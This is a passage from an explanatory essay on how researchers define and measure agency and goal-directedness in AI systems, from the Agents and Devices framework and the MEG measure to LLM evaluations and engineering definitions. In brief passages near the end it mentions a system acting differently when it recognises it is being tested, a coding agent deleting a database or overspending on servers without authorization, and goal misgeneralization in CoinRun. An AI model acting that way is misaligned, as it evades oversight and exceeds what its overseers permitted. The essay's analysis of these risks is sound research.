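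Something else therefore has to distinguish informative goals from trivial ones, and one candidate is simplicity. Arguments that infer goals from coherent choices have the same problem. Writing down the rock's utility function requires describing its entire history, so the function is no shorter than a record of what happened. Dennett made the same point about naming pictures. One picture can have a short name like "F", but a system with a name for every possible 900-dot picture needs names up to 900 bits long. The goal "win at chess", by contrast, is short and helps predict games AlphaZero hasn't played yet.

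The other candidate is predictive gain, which McGregor and colleagues acknowledge is missing from their framework. They suspect that limits on memory and computation may help explain why some attributions are more useful than others. A simplified version of a known puzzle shows why such limits matter. A driver needs the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has already passed the first. If she always turns, she takes the first exit, and if she never turns, she misses both. If she turns with probability p at each exit, she takes the second with probability (1 − p)p, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. Turning at random with probability 1/2 is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver without memory, while a driver with memory could take the right exit every time.

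### Comparing agents with devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg combine simplicity and prediction in one calculation. A device description gives a system's output directly from its inputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually chooses the best action for achieving it. The observer gives every description a weight in advance. Let M_d be the weighted average of the probabilities that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and let M_g be the same for the agent descriptions. If the observer initially considers the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

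P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

This removes the advantage of the trivial utility function. For example, a robot that makes six moves, each in one of four directions, has 4^6 = 4,096 possible paths. If there is one trivial goal for each path and all have equal weight, together they give the observed path a probability of 1/4,096, the same as random guessing.

In an invented example, a robot is in an open grid with a lamp due east of it. The only agent description is that the robot is heading for the lamp, which gives each move toward the lamp a probability of 0.85. The two device descriptions, "always go east" and "choose a direction at random", have equal weight. The robot moves east six times.

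- Agent: 0.85^6 ≈ 0.377.
- Device: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.25^6) ≈ 0.500.

The device description is more probable, and the probability that the robot is an agent is 0.377/(0.377 + 0.500), or about 43%. Now suppose that after three moves somebody puts the lamp due north of the robot, and the robot makes its remaining three moves north. The agent description still gives 0.377. "Always go east" now gives zero, so the device descriptions together give only 0.5 × 0.25^6 ≈ 0.00012. The agent description is now more probable by about 3,090 to 1.

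This result depends on which devices the observer considered. If we add a third device, "step toward the lamp", and weight all three equally, they give about 0.333 and the agent's advantage falls to 1.13 to 1. A simple light sensor connected to wheels could follow that rule. The observer could tell the two descriptions apart by building a wall in front of the lamp, because a robot with the goal would go around the wall, while one that only follows the rule would keep pushing against it.

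Orseau, McGill and Legg tested their method on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's response could depend only on its last move and what was in the next cell in that direction. This gave 24 possible situations and 4^24 deterministic devices, or about 280 trillion. There were four goals, one for each balloon. The experimenters chose the paths themselves, and the table shows how well each kind of description fitted them. The numbers are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

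| Path | Device | Agent | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then switches to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

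The path that switches balloons counts as an agent's only because the experimenters allowed goals to change. With one fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.1, and the method would have favored the device description. On the random path, both descriptions did worse than guessing, which would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6 by giving each direction a probability of 1/4. The method still gave the device description a probability of 92%, because it only compares the two kinds of description with each other.

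*Agents and Devices* treats the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. It finds a clearer case for an agent description in the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind, which can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of numbers, while the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. A system can therefore be a good candidate for an agent description even if it only reacts to its current input.

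The method is harder to apply without a small, fixed set of descriptions. One general approach gives a description of n bits a weight of 2^−n. But a device description can be any program, including one that interprets agent descriptions, so describing a system as a device never takes more than a fixed number of bits beyond those needed to describe it as an agent. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect, but it can make everything look like an agent, because the penalty does not count the planning calculations in agent descriptions. Orseau, McGill and Legg suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. This may be sensible, but another observer could choose a different penalty and reach a different conclusion.

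McGregor and colleagues consider their result about deterministic systems a challenge to the method in *Agents and Devices*. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. Their proof shows that any deterministic behaviour can be described as an agent's. But *Agents and Devices* only needs one kind of description to predict better than the other after allowing for complexity, and it explicitly makes the answer relative to what the observer already knows.

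### Choosing a reference frame

Abel and colleagues argue that every measurement of agency depends on prior choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, treating goals and adaptation as separate conditions although the original account combined them. Each of the resulting four conditions requires a choice:

- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as a separate object. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and this can change which policy is optimal.
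- **Source of action.** Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables are in the causal model. Kenton and colleagues say the same about their own test for agents.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. To exclude this goal, one needs a principle such as simplicity, usefulness or maximum entropy.
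- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy can produce different actions in different states, but always the same action in the same state. It is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if the policy itself has to change.

A working thermostat may be an agent in a frame that counts any change in output as adaptation, but not in one that requires a change in the rule that determines the output. People using these two frames can still agree about everything that happens in the room.

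Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and say they have neither a rigorous definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof of their main claim. Their supporting claims are also weaker than the main one. For example, they claim that many systems count as adaptive under one frame but not under another. This doesn't show that the same is true of every system, or that the conflicting frames are equally good.

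They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from the choice being necessary. Velocity is relative to a frame too. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second, her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are exact, a simple rule converts one into the other, and observers in both frames agree on whether she reaches the next carriage before the train stops.

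The comparison partly favours the sceptic, because physicists know how to convert velocities between frames, but nobody has a similar rule for agency. But some frames for agency predict better than others, whereas physics doesn't single out the train or the ground as the correct frame. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power, and if that worked, the choice would not be arbitrary.

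Thermodynamics has a closer parallel. Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, argues that agency refers partly to how people describe events. In the widest sense, an agent is anything people treat as an outside influence without explaining its behaviour. A rock that hits the Moon is an agent in this sense to someone studying only the Moon's surface. Rovelli distinguishes this from the agency of a person, whose internal workings are too complex for others to reconstruct. The description of a person as an agent is relative to a set of large-scale variables, which must be accessible to the people using them and whose present values must approximately determine their future values most of the time. Temperature and pressure meet this requirement for a gas, but a random selection of its molecules would not.

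### An objection and an alternative

Brett Kagan, Valentina Baccetti and colleagues objected in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that if agency depends on the frame, it is a property of perspective rather than of the system, and so is not objective. This conclusion is too strong, because a property can depend on something else and still be objective. For example, an amount of chocolate that is harmless to a person can poison a dog, and both facts are objective. But the objection is reasonable if the frame is arbitrary.

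Kagan and colleagues propose looking at how a system processes information, and divide systems into three classes:

- **Class I** systems have no memory and respond directly to the current input.
- **Class II** systems have an internal state that carries information about earlier inputs, but they transform inputs by a fixed rule.
- **Class III** systems change the rule itself in response to their own earlier activity. If T_t is the rule at time t and R_t is the output, the next rule is T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t), where G describes how the rule adapts.

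They consider Class III necessary for agency but not sufficient. To illustrate the classes, they simulated a thermostat, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past inputs, and a version of that component that also adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed each one varying signals and measured how strongly the output followed the input. This relationship stayed constant in the thermostat and settled in the ordinary component, but kept changing in the adaptive one.

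The simulated thermostat was a strange choice because its switch followed a fixed timetable regardless of the input, whereas a real thermostat responds to temperature. Kagan and colleagues also put classical on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is engineers' name for on/off control. There may be a real difference, since many thermostats turn on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Between those temperatures, whether the thermostat calls for heat depends on whether the heat is already on.

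A more serious problem is that the boundary between Class II and Class III depends on what counts as the rule. If we treat T_t as part of the system's internal state, then G is a fixed rule for updating that state, and the same system belongs in Class II. The coding loop is ambiguous in this way. Its parameters usually stay fixed while it runs, but the text it has already produced changes how it responds to the next error message. Whether the loop is in Class II or Class III depends on whether we count that text as part of its state or as a change to its rule. Kagan and colleagues have found a useful way to measure memory and adaptation, but they still have to choose a frame to decide which systems could be agents.

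## Formal measures of goal-directedness

Once someone has specified a system's boundary, the relevant variables and a list of possible goals, they can calculate how far the system pursues one of those goals. Researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, have proposed ways to do this and tried some of them on small simulated worlds and on language models.

### Changing what an action brings about

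Kenton and colleagues make their test for agents exact with a causal model, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In their example of the mouse on ice, the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. They give each variable a mechanism, which specifies how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the chance that the cheese is on each side, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy.

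The experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the policy changes. Carrying the mouse to the other square once would not test this, because the mouse would have no chance to learn and adjust.

Swapping the cheese changes the mouse's policy, and so does making the ice more slippery. If the mouse now ends up where it chose with probability only 0.25, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, choosing left gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The mouse should therefore choose left, because it will probably slide right.

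So far, the mouse might want the cheese or might just like the right-hand square. To find out which, the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely to be in either square, so the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting the cheese. If the mouse then stops caring how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

The same interventions work on the thermostat. The table extends Kenton and colleagues' example by adding the comfort of the people in the room, which depends on the temperature.

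| What the experimenter changes | Thermostat alone | Thermostat with its designers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | On below 19 degrees, off above 21 | On below 19 degrees, off above 21 |
| The heater now cools the room | Same rule | On above 21 degrees, off below 19 |
| People are now comfortable at 25 degrees | Same rule | Higher thresholds |
| The heater now cools, but temperature no longer affects anyone's comfort | Same rule | No reason to change the rule |

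If the system includes the designers, the rule changes when the heater changes, but only while temperature affects comfort. Temperature is therefore a means to the goal of comfort.

If the modeller leaves comfort out of the diagram, however, the method labels temperature as the goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, the method treats the direct causes of an omitted goal as goals and the direct effects of an omitted decision as decisions.

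The number of agents the method finds can also depend on which variables the model includes. Some learning programs have a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which picks the action with the highest estimate. In a detailed model of such a program, the method finds two agents, a critic that tries to estimate accurately and an actor that tries to follow the estimates. In a less detailed model, it finds a single agent that pursues reward. Both descriptions are accurate, but a modeller who treated only the critic as an agent could wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

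Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses the best available policy after every intervention, which real animals such as mice do not do. Another is that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way, which is feasible in a simulation but hardly possible with a company or a person.

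### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who had both worked on this test, later helped develop an alternative. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that one can write the same causal model with or without separate mechanism variables, and that the earlier method finds an agent only if they are included. The paper also replaces the yes-or-no answer with a measure of degree. Following Dennett's intentional stance, it calls a decision goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that one can predict the decision by assuming it optimises that function.

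MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), needs a causal model with a decision D, the information s available when D occurs, and a utility function U that depends on the outcome. It also needs a prediction of what a system pursuing U would do. A clumsy mouse can still be after the cheese, so the prediction should not assume perfect choices. For each level of expected utility that some policy can achieve, the method therefore takes the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible, as measured by entropy.

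For a single decision, these policies all have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of option d and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the policy chooses the best option more and more reliably. A negative β favours bad options. Such policies are called softly optimal. For a series of decisions, the formula replaces E[U | d, s] with a value that also allows for later choices of the same imperfect kind.

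MEG is the accuracy of the best prediction in this family, minus the accuracy of guessing at random. For a system with policy π that faces n options,

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ln π_β(D | s) − ln(1/n)],

where E_π is the average over what the system actually does. If there are several decisions, the terms for each are added before taking the average.

Suppose the cheese is always on the right, getting it has utility 1, and missing it has utility −1. The predicted chance of going right is then e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The table shows how well different values of β predict the behavior of a mouse that goes right 80% of the time.

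| β | Predicted chance of going right | Accuracy above random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.101 |
| 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.193 |
| 1.47 | 0.95 | 0.053 |

The best prediction is 0.80, which gives an MEG of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 ≈ 0.193. If the mouse always goes right, raising β keeps improving the prediction, and MEG is ln 2, or about 0.693. If it chooses at random, no prediction is better than a uniform guess, and MEG is 0. The first result matches the 0.19 that MacDermott and colleagues get for a mouse that sees cheese on a random side and goes toward it 80% of the time.

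A mouse that goes left 80% of the time also scores 0.193, because setting β = −0.69 predicts its behavior equally well. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because consistently avoiding cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently finding it. They suggest that anyone who dislikes it could make the scores negative for policies that do worse than chance.

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. But the score does depend on the number of decisions. Its maximum is ln 2 for one choice between two options and about 13.9 for 20 such choices, since a longer record can provide more evidence of a goal. A higher score on a longer task therefore doesn't mean the system is trying harder.

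Finding the best β is straightforward when the utility function is known. A program adjusts β until the predicted policy has the same expected utility as the real one. The 80% mouse has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The program starts with random guessing, which has an expected utility of 0, and raises β until the prediction also reaches 0.6. There is only one peak, so the search can't settle on the wrong one.

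### When the goal is unknown

An investigator may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. For example, a program that recommends videos might be changing its users' opinions in a direction nobody has thought to check. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues choose a class of utility functions and define MEG as the highest score that any of them achieves. If the only variable of interest is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try, because the mouse can prefer cheese, prefer to avoid it, or be indifferent. For larger problems, they represent the utility function with a neural network and search for the best network and the best β together. This search can miss the best combination, so its result is only a lower bound on MEG.

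The class of utility functions must exclude those that depend directly on the system's own actions. Otherwise every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, for the same reason that everything maximises some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes. One has to measure goal-directedness toward something the text affects, such as whether a test passes.

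They also prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through some earlier set of variables, the system is at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the outcome. If a system is working toward an outcome next week and can affect it only through tomorrow's state, its effect on tomorrow's state must therefore show evidence of this, and an observer need not wait a week. However, a high score can't distinguish a means from an end. Kenton and colleagues can do so by cutting the causal link between the two.

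MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The player starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff between them. At each move, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the player one extra square up. The player gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for landing on the cliff, and loses 1 for landing on any other square.

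In one experiment, they took a good policy and replaced some of its actions with random ones.

| Rate of random actions | MEG for the game's own reward | Highest MEG found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

In the other, they made the goal area larger and measured an optimal policy for each size.

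| Squares in the goal area | MEG for the game's own reward | Highest MEG found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The scores mostly behave as they should. A policy scores lower when it takes more random actions, and also when its task is easier, because success is then weaker evidence of a goal. The exception is a slight rise between three goal squares and four. In the second table, the right-hand column stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behavior better than the game's own reward does. With a single goal square, the search found no function that predicts as well as the game's own reward, so it can miss the best one.

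It is harder to explain why the optimal policy scored 37.8 with one goal square, while a policy with only 10% random actions scored 2.4. If the two experiments used otherwise similar settings, the likely reason is that random actions don't produce the pattern of mistakes built into the formula. A softly optimal policy makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas a random action is as likely to go toward the cliff as away from it. A system can therefore score low because its mistakes don't fit the formula, even if it pursues the goal most of the time.

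These experiments were small enough to run on a laptop. The method requires an environment where the experimenter can try different policies, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be infeasible for large systems.

### Ability and willingness in language models

MEG doesn't separate a system that hardly tries from one that tries and fails. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use the abilities one has toward a given goal. Their score is

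GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random),

where R_actual is the model's average result on a task, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_able is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than random.

In an invented example, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. A random pair averages 16 cm, and the best pair reaches 18 cm. One model measures blocks well enough to average 17.8 cm but actually averages 17.2 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A second model measures badly even when measuring is its only task, so it could average only 17.0 cm. It does average that, so it scores 1 even though its towers are shorter than the first model's.

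Everitt and colleagues estimate R_able by giving the model each part of the task separately. In their tests, blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model can measure each block any number of times. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm after one measurement and about 0.27 cm after averaging nine. The experimenters record the model's errors when it only has to measure, then use those errors in 10,000 simulated attempts at the whole task.

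There were four main tasks:

- **Information gathering:** measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks between two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** choose such an arrangement and build it, while 20% of actions turn into random ones and 20% of replies include a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
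- **Combined:** do all this without knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues tested three Gemini, three GPT and two Claude models in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even they seemed to score somewhat below 1 on the information-gathering and combined tasks, although the margins of error were too wide to be sure. Most of the other models clearly scored below 1 on some tasks.

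When models failed, it was usually because they measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. In another, it measured four blocks, took three more readings of each of the two that seemed tallest, and built the best tower. The score is an average over runs because the same model can evidently be careless in one and careful in another.

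These results differ from ordinary performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so they scored lower for goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks and, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, in a similar order on a test of whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower. This consistency suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task.

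Long conversations can make language models less accurate, which could have produced the same pattern. To check this, Everitt and colleagues guided the Gemini models through a task one part at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves, so length was not the full explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

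"Willingness" may not be the right word for what was missing. Companies may train models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal effectively. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only goal-directedness toward the goal in the prompt. They also assume that models use their abilities more fully on small tasks. If a model also measures a single block carelessly, they will underestimate its ability, and its goal-directedness score will be too high.

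The scores exclude models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies, so the results describe an earlier generation of systems. The more recent *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also checks ability first, using standard capability tests, since an agent may fail consistently because it can't do the task. It then alters the environment and adds further goals to test whether the agent's behaviour still fits the original goal.

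### Objections to the measurements

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. They support this with several variations on the mouse example.

In one variation, there is no cheese. Every way of walking around is then equally good for getting cheese, so Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, under the definition, any agent is goal-directed toward anything it can't influence. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is 0 for every policy if a decision can't affect the utility function. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in this case, so all policies are equally goal-directed. That is true, but only because none of them is goal-directed at all, which is the sensible result.

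They also imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move. The stone has only one option, so its maximum score is ln 1 = 0. A black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes is slightly harder to handle, because a modeller might draw the mouse's direction as affecting its utility. But if both directions lead to the same utility, the only softly optimal policy is the random one, and MEG is again 0. The score would change only if the modeller counted being swallowed from the left and from the right as different outcomes.

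The objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something to eat now, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how a measure could distinguish a goal from the same goal with an extra condition. No theorem gives a general way to do this. MEG scores each candidate goal, but the highest score can go to the wrong one. In the grid experiment, the policy was optimal for reaching an area of four squares, but a narrower goal predicted it better than that one did.

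An experimenter can distinguish between some of these goals by replacing the cheese with bread or by making the mouse wait before eating the cheese. Not all of them need to be distinguished, since a person guarding a pantry needs to know whether the mouse will take the cheese and may not care why. But every test leaves finer distinctions untested, and someone has to decide which ones matter.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG requires a causal model without loops, but interactions between agents can create them. When two mice want the same cheese, for example, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first to do. If mouse B sees mouse A walk away from the cheese, A may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can deal with such loops, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with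 the number of possible decisions.

This objection partly stands. If B's policy is fixed, B is just another part of A's environment, and one can calculate A's score as usual. Kenton and colleagues' models also allow policies to depend on each other in a loop, but their method can't always determine how many agents there are. In one of their examples, a robot helps a person and shares the person's utility function, and the method assigns all the decisions to a single agent. It would probably do the same with two mice that shared a goal. Calculating what happens as each mouse adapts to the other is also still difficult. This matters for AI systems that deal with people or with other AI systems.

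These measurements depend on the choice of variables and goals, but that doesn't make them subjective. Two people who make the same choices get the same number, just as two people who use the same reference frame get the same velocity for an object.

### Looking for goals inside the system

One can also look inside a system instead of judging it by its behaviour. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) train a probe (a classifier) to recognise goal-directed policies. They generate some policies at random and others by choosing a random reward and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. With equal numbers of each, they define a policy's goal-directedness as p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the probe assigns to the policy having come from a reward. For example, a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

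The first test used 10,000 small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which the random policies did more often. This fits the idea that an agent with distant goals keeps moving and preserves its options. But a policy that aims to remain in its starting state would look undirected on this measure, even though it pursues its goal perfectly.

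Xu and Rivera then trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, while others learned from only one, chosen at random. They likened this to the difference between frequent and rare rewards, where rare rewards should favour planning further ahead. By applying a probe to the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, they could tell the two kinds apart even when the models had been trained on a different set of problems. Models that had learned from ten tokens fell between the two.

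The difference the probe found may not be goal-directedness. Learning from one token changes a model less than learning from hundreds, and a probe could detect that even if the models pursued goals in the same way. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary, and they don't test whether the models with higher scores behave in a more goal-directed way.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then used a different kind of probe to try to identify each network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The probe did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks can carry out the same goal in so many ways that the weights show no common trace of it.

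This result shows that probes can fail, but it doesn't show that goals can't be detected in a network. Xu and Rivera's probe used activations, which depend on how a network processes particular inputs, while the probe that failed used raw weights. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard make a better argument about the surroundings. A mouse might reliably find cheese by learning to look for something yellow, even if nothing in its brain represents cheese. Someone watching its behaviour would conclude that it seeks cheese, but a probe of its brain would find a representation of yellow. This makes it sensible for *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* to use both methods, testing behaviour and checking whether a probe can recover information about the goal from the agent's activations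 before and after it reasons. Even so, a system can hold information about a goal without acting on it.

### Moving the coin

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) how changing the environment can distinguish between two goals. They trained systems to play CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The systems learned to get it reliably, and either "reach the coin" or "go right" could explain this behavior equally well.

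The researchers then put the coin in other places. The systems still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Go right" now predicted their behaviour better than "reach the coin".

The mouse is an example of such a case. If the cheese is always on the right and the mouse always goes right, its MEG score for getting the cheese is 0.693. If the cheese is then equally likely to be on either side and the mouse still always goes right, it moves toward the cheese half the time. No softly optimal policy for getting the cheese predicts this better than guessing, so the score falls to 0. Its score for being on the right remains 0.693. The initial cheese score correctly described the observed behaviour but was a poor guide to what the mouse would do next.

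MacDermott and colleagues recognise this limitation. They suggest that measuring MEG in altered environments, an approach similar to Kenton and colleagues' interventions, might separate a system's true goals from ones that just happen to fit its behaviour, but they leave this for future work.

A developer who asks what "the system" is trying to do can also get different answers depending on whether its boundary includes the training process. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the trained players less likely to ignore it. The training process therefore responds to where the coin is, and counts as directed toward the coin on Kenton and colleagues' definition. But the finished player, which no longer learns, mostly goes right.

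Moving the coin leaves other explanations open. "Go right" and "reach the wall at the end" still predict the same behaviour, and separating them would require a level that ends somewhere else. The player might also fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place, which would be a problem of perception. Or its goal might be "reach the coin if it is at the end of the level", which fits everything it did in both versions. More tests can rule out particular explanations, but some goals will always predict the same behaviour on every test so far and different behaviour on the next. The problem is especially hard with a system that can recognise when it is being tested, because it could behave one way in every altered level and another in ordinary use.

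## Working definitions for engineering and regulation

Engineers and lawmakers often need to know only whether a particular interface, test or rule applies to a system. They can stipulate what "agent" means for that purpose and judge the definition by whether it works. This is much easier than measuring goal-directedness, because they don't have to find out what the system is actually trying to achieve.

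### A model that runs tools in a loop

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, was reluctant to use the word "agent" for about two years because people seemed to mean different things by it. His *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”* records some of these meanings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described agents as AI systems that do work for people independently. The French company Mistral described them as autonomous systems that can plan and use tools, which Willison translated as a set of instructions and some tools running in a loop. A textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth counted worms, thermostats and countries as agents. Willison also asked for definitions on Twitter and got 211, which he had Google's Gemini model sort into 13 groups.

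By September 2025, Willison had changed his mind. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) adopts the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs at the model's request, such as a web search. "To achieve a goal" means mainly that the loop has a stopping condition. Willison did not specify who sets the goal, because one model can already set goals for another. He also saw no need to require memory, because the record of earlier tool calls serves as short-term memory.

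The coding loop is clearly an agent under Willison's definition. The rock, the thermostat and AlphaZero fail because they contain no language model, but Willison was defining only LLM agents, so this doesn't show that they lack agency in a wider sense. Without that restriction, AlphaZero would probably pass, since it makes moves until the game ends. The thermostat would fail only because its loop never stops, which is an odd reason to exclude it. Willison's definition also covers a chatbot that runs several web searches before recommending a restaurant, although many people wouldn't call it an agent.

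Stating a definition can still resolve a disagreement. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that agents would take about a decade, a day after Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents. Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern who keeps learning on the job. Willison agreed that this kind of agent wouldn't arrive in 2025, but thought good coding agents had already arrived. That left a factual question about how useful coding agents were, since Karpathy had found them unhelpful on an unusual project of his.

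A stricter definition can also help engineers identify systems whose courses of action they can't examine before use. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* requires an agent to have a goal, a memory, an interface to its environment, and a general-purpose way of generating courses of action while it runs. This excludes software that keeps a group of servers in a specified state by applying fixed corrections, which engineers can examine in advance. It probably also excludes AlphaZero, which relies on a complete model of the game.

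If an agent responds to a fault by renting more servers, an ordinary resource limit may stop it only after it has spent the money, so engineers need a system that checks the budget before each purchase. They also need to distinguish what the agent can do from what it is authorized to do, because a coding agent may be able to delete a database that nobody authorized it to touch.

### Grading systems by degree

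Others have graded systems without drawing a single line between agents and non-agents. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted researchers to anticipate harms from systems that were not yet in wide use. They also wanted to counter the belief that developers fully control how their systems behave. They named four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

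- **Underspecification:** it can achieve a goal without detailed instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

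For example, a system that compiles a literature review when given only the topic has more agency than a search engine, whose user has to choose and read the papers and write the review. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same characteristics to separate the risks of agents from those of chatbots. An agent can hack a website directly, while a person has to run a chatbot's malicious code before it does harm.

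Chan and colleagues hold that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because they affect only the product they are making. This view makes sense for someone trying to anticipate unforeseen social harms, but it would be a poor guide for a factory safety inspector, who has to worry about a robot arm hitting a worker.

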